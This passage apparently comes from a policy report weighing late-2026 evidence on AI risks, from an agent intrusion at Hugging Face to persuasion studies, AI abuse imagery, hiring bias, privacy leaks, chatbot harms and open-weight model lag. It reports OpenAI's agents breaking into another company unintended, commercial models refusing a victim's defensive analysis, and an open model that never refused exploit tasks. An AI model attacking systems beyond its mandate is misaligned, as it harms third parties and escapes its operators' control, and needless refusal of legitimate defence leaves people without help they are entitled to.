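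Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that "autonomous, AI-driven offensive tooling is no longer theoretical". The company wrote this before it knew that the agents involved belonged to OpenAI. The sentence is about hacking, a risk the company had already accepted as real. The disclosure does not mention the company's earlier comments on loss of control, so it should not be presented as a retraction of them.

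OpenAI's later disclosures make the case more relevant to loss of control. The Record quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying that the company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. If he is right, AI agents attacked a company although nobody wanted them to. Under the definition in the EU's final Code, this was at most a partial loss of control. OpenAI had failed to direct its agents, at least for a time, but people could still stop the attack, since Hugging Face removed the intruder and rebuilt the affected machines.

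The recorded damage was limited. Hugging Face found unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. When it published the disclosure, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached partners' or customers' data. An event that began as a failure to control AI agents could therefore also have been a privacy breach, which critics class as a concrete harm rather than a speculative risk.

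The intrusion shows that agents can cause real harm outside a test, but not that they could keep control of systems against sustained resistance or that a larger failure would kill anyone. A single event is also a poor basis for estimating how often such failures will happen. Suppose someone sees a 1 percent chance that companies will permanently lose control of advanced AI, and thinks an incident like this was three times as likely if they will lose control as if they won't. That person should raise their estimate to about 3 percent. Someone who thinks minor failures are equally likely either way should not change their estimate, though they would still have good reason to want tests run more safely.

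The disclosure also describes a drawback of safety measures that the critics had not stressed. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face said this did not count against safeguards on commercial models, and advised other companies to have a capable model they can run themselves ready before an attack. A small company without the chips or staff to do this would be worse off.

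Delangue argues that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic who calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. The episode supports Delangue's view that open models are useful to skilled defenders, but it shows little about hospitals.

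### Manipulation

Hugging Face argued in 2024 that persuasion depended too much on context to evaluate in a model alone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it in conversations with people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them.

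The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers let the debaters choose the issues, paid them to prepare, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

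The AI won largely by supplying more material. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods, since their suspicion that a partner had made things up barely correlated with the share of claims that were wrong.

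In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised donations by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, most of the effect had disappeared. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They found no lasting effect on donations from either.

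These results answer part of Hugging Face's objection, because researchers can now measure persuasion and compare it with what skilled people achieve. But the AI lost its advantage when it had to write short messages. The participants had also agreed to conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and a political campaign would struggle to get strangers to do the same.

Persuasion is also broader than harmful manipulation, which under the Code requires strategic distortion. The Code's definition would cover giving a million voters plausible falsehoods, but not giving a voter 30 accurate arguments for a policy. The study suggests that many voters would not notice the falsehoods, but it doesn't show that anyone has changed an election this way.

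All the AI models in the study came from large companies. But *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that in earlier large experiments, persuasiveness depended more on how rich in facts a model's answers were than on the model's size. If that holds generally, a small open-weight model could be nearly as persuasive as a leading one, and knowing that a developer is far from the frontier would be less reassuring about manipulation than it is about biological weapons. The same paper reports conflicting results on whether tailoring messages to a person's psychology makes them much more persuasive.

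### Sexual images of children and adults

In 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to find and remove child abuse material, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse, according to its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026). IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a 14 percent increase from the previous year, which implies about 7,000 in 2024.

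That average does not show how the material changed. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) counts 3,440 AI videos in 2025, up from about 13 the year before, a rise of 26,362 percent. Still images, if the counts are comparable, fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600 in 2025.

The number of AI-generated still images then rose again. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025 and at almost three times that year's monthly rate. These counts depend partly on where analysts look. The IWF also says AI material is still a relatively small share of all the reports it handles.

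In the first half of 2026, children made 420 reports to a British removal service about sexual images they believed someone had faked of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). These counts do not depend on analysts' searches. Some of the images may have come from ordinary editing software. Many children probably never report such images, so the true number is likely higher.

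The largest recorded episode involving adults is still the mass of sexualised images that Grok generated. Smaller operators had been producing such images for longer. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that make fake nude images from photographs of people. Together the sites had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months.

Small and open-weight developers contribute a great deal to this harm. Someone can download an open image model, train it further on abusive pictures and run it at home, where no company can see or stop them. The model doesn't need to be near the frontier, so a compute threshold is almost irrelevant. Britain has addressed the problem more directly by making it a crime to adapt a model to produce child abuse material.

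### Discrimination, privacy and chatbot users

Lawsuits have added to the evidence on discrimination. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American case about widely used recruitment software, a federal judge decided in May 2025 that applicants aged 40 and over could pursue age discrimination claims together. Workday had told the court that its software was involved in rejecting 1.1 billion applications during the period in question. At that scale, a single fault could affect a very large number of applications, but the ruling did not find that the software discriminated, and Workday denies that it does.

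An experiment at the University of Washington, published in 2025, comes closer to measuring what AI adds to human prejudice. In it, 528 people chose between job applicants. They chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI advice or unbiased advice, but they followed severely biased advice about 90 percent of the time. Critics had seldom applied this test of marginal risk to bias, and the result clearly shows an added risk. The jobs were imaginary, so the number of people who lose real ones this way remains unknown.

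Recent privacy breaches mostly came from ordinary security and design failures. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries, including users' chats. That August, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, because sharing one also created a public page. Neither case involved a model reciting its training data, which is what privacy tests of models usually measure. Better security would have protected these users more than better model tests, and it would also have made the companies' models harder to steal.

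Evidence of harm to chatbot users was sparse in 2024 and has grown more since then than evidence on the other disputed risks. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate doesn't show how many of them the chatbot harmed or helped, since people in crisis may turn to whatever is available.

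In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, a start-up whose chatbots play characters, agreed to settle several families' claims. A settlement does not prove that a chatbot caused a death, but the cases show that a young company can face serious allegations of harm without training a frontier model. They also show that a list of documented harms drawn up in 2024 could miss one that became prominent within a year.

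### How far open-weight models lag

How much a small or open-weight developer adds to hacking and biology risks depends largely on how far its model trails the best closed ones. The best-studied example is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The table gives recent estimates of the lag.

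| Source | What it compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, leading open models from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

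It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so the lag it measures has shrunk. Epoch AI put the general lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, in which case a four-month lag would be closer to eight. But its figures rely partly on private tests that may have run open models through outside services, which can make the models perform worse.

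A lag of only months can also hide a large difference in ability. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking, but it scored 21 percent on CAISI's test of turning software flaws into attacks, while Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the next leading open model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was also well behind the best American models.

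CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though it did not check whether the answers were correct. The model refused most of the openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can also remove its refusals.

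Z.ai was worth about $65 billion in July 2026, but its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million. California's law reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would have excused Z.ai, the maker of the strongest open-weight model, from those duties even if the model had passed the law's compute threshold. The EU's rules don't have this gap because they ignore company size.

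A volunteer project that trains its own model is usually much further behind than Z.ai, so its release adds little to the danger from hacking or the misuse of biology while stronger models are free to download. A start-up that adapts GLM-5.2 could add more danger, for example by training it to attack hospital software, but adapting it to summarize contracts probably adds almost none.

| Risk or harm | Evidence in 2024 | Evidence in late 2026 | Do small or open-weight developers contribute? |
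|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Knowledge tests and small studies; little sign of added danger | One large trial with no significant effect on novices; expert scores on knowledge tests; no evidence from trials with 2026 models | Leading open models may, with removable safeguards; most small developers' models add little |
| Cyberattack | Models failed most apprentice-level tasks | Expert-level results, completed simulated attacks, reported criminal and state use | Yes, through leading open models about 4–7 months behind; few small developers train one |
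| Loss of control | Mainly argument and laboratory examples | A real intrusion by a developer's agents, with limited recorded damage | Possibly, as open agents improve; the July 2026 case involved a large closed developer |
| Manipulation | Early experiments with mixed results against humans | AI beat experts in text conversations; most of the effect faded within months | Probably, since model size seems to matter less |
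| Sexual images of children | About 7,000 AI images and videos found in the year | 8,029 in 2025; 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026 | Yes, heavily; offenders can adapt open image models |
| Sexual images of adults | Widely used "undressing" websites | An estimated three million sexualised images in 11 days from one large company's product | Yes, but large companies do too |
| Discrimination | Bias in tests and mock hiring | Large lawsuits; evidence that people follow biased advice; few counts of real victims | Yes, if they sell or adapt tools for decisions about people |
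| Privacy breaches | Leaks and models that repeated personal data | Exposed chat records at several companies | Yes, whenever they hold users' data |
| Harm to chatbot users | A few reported deaths and a first prominent lawsuit | More lawsuits and settlements; about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week showing signs of suicidal planning or intent, cause unknown | Yes, including start-ups that offer companion chatbots |
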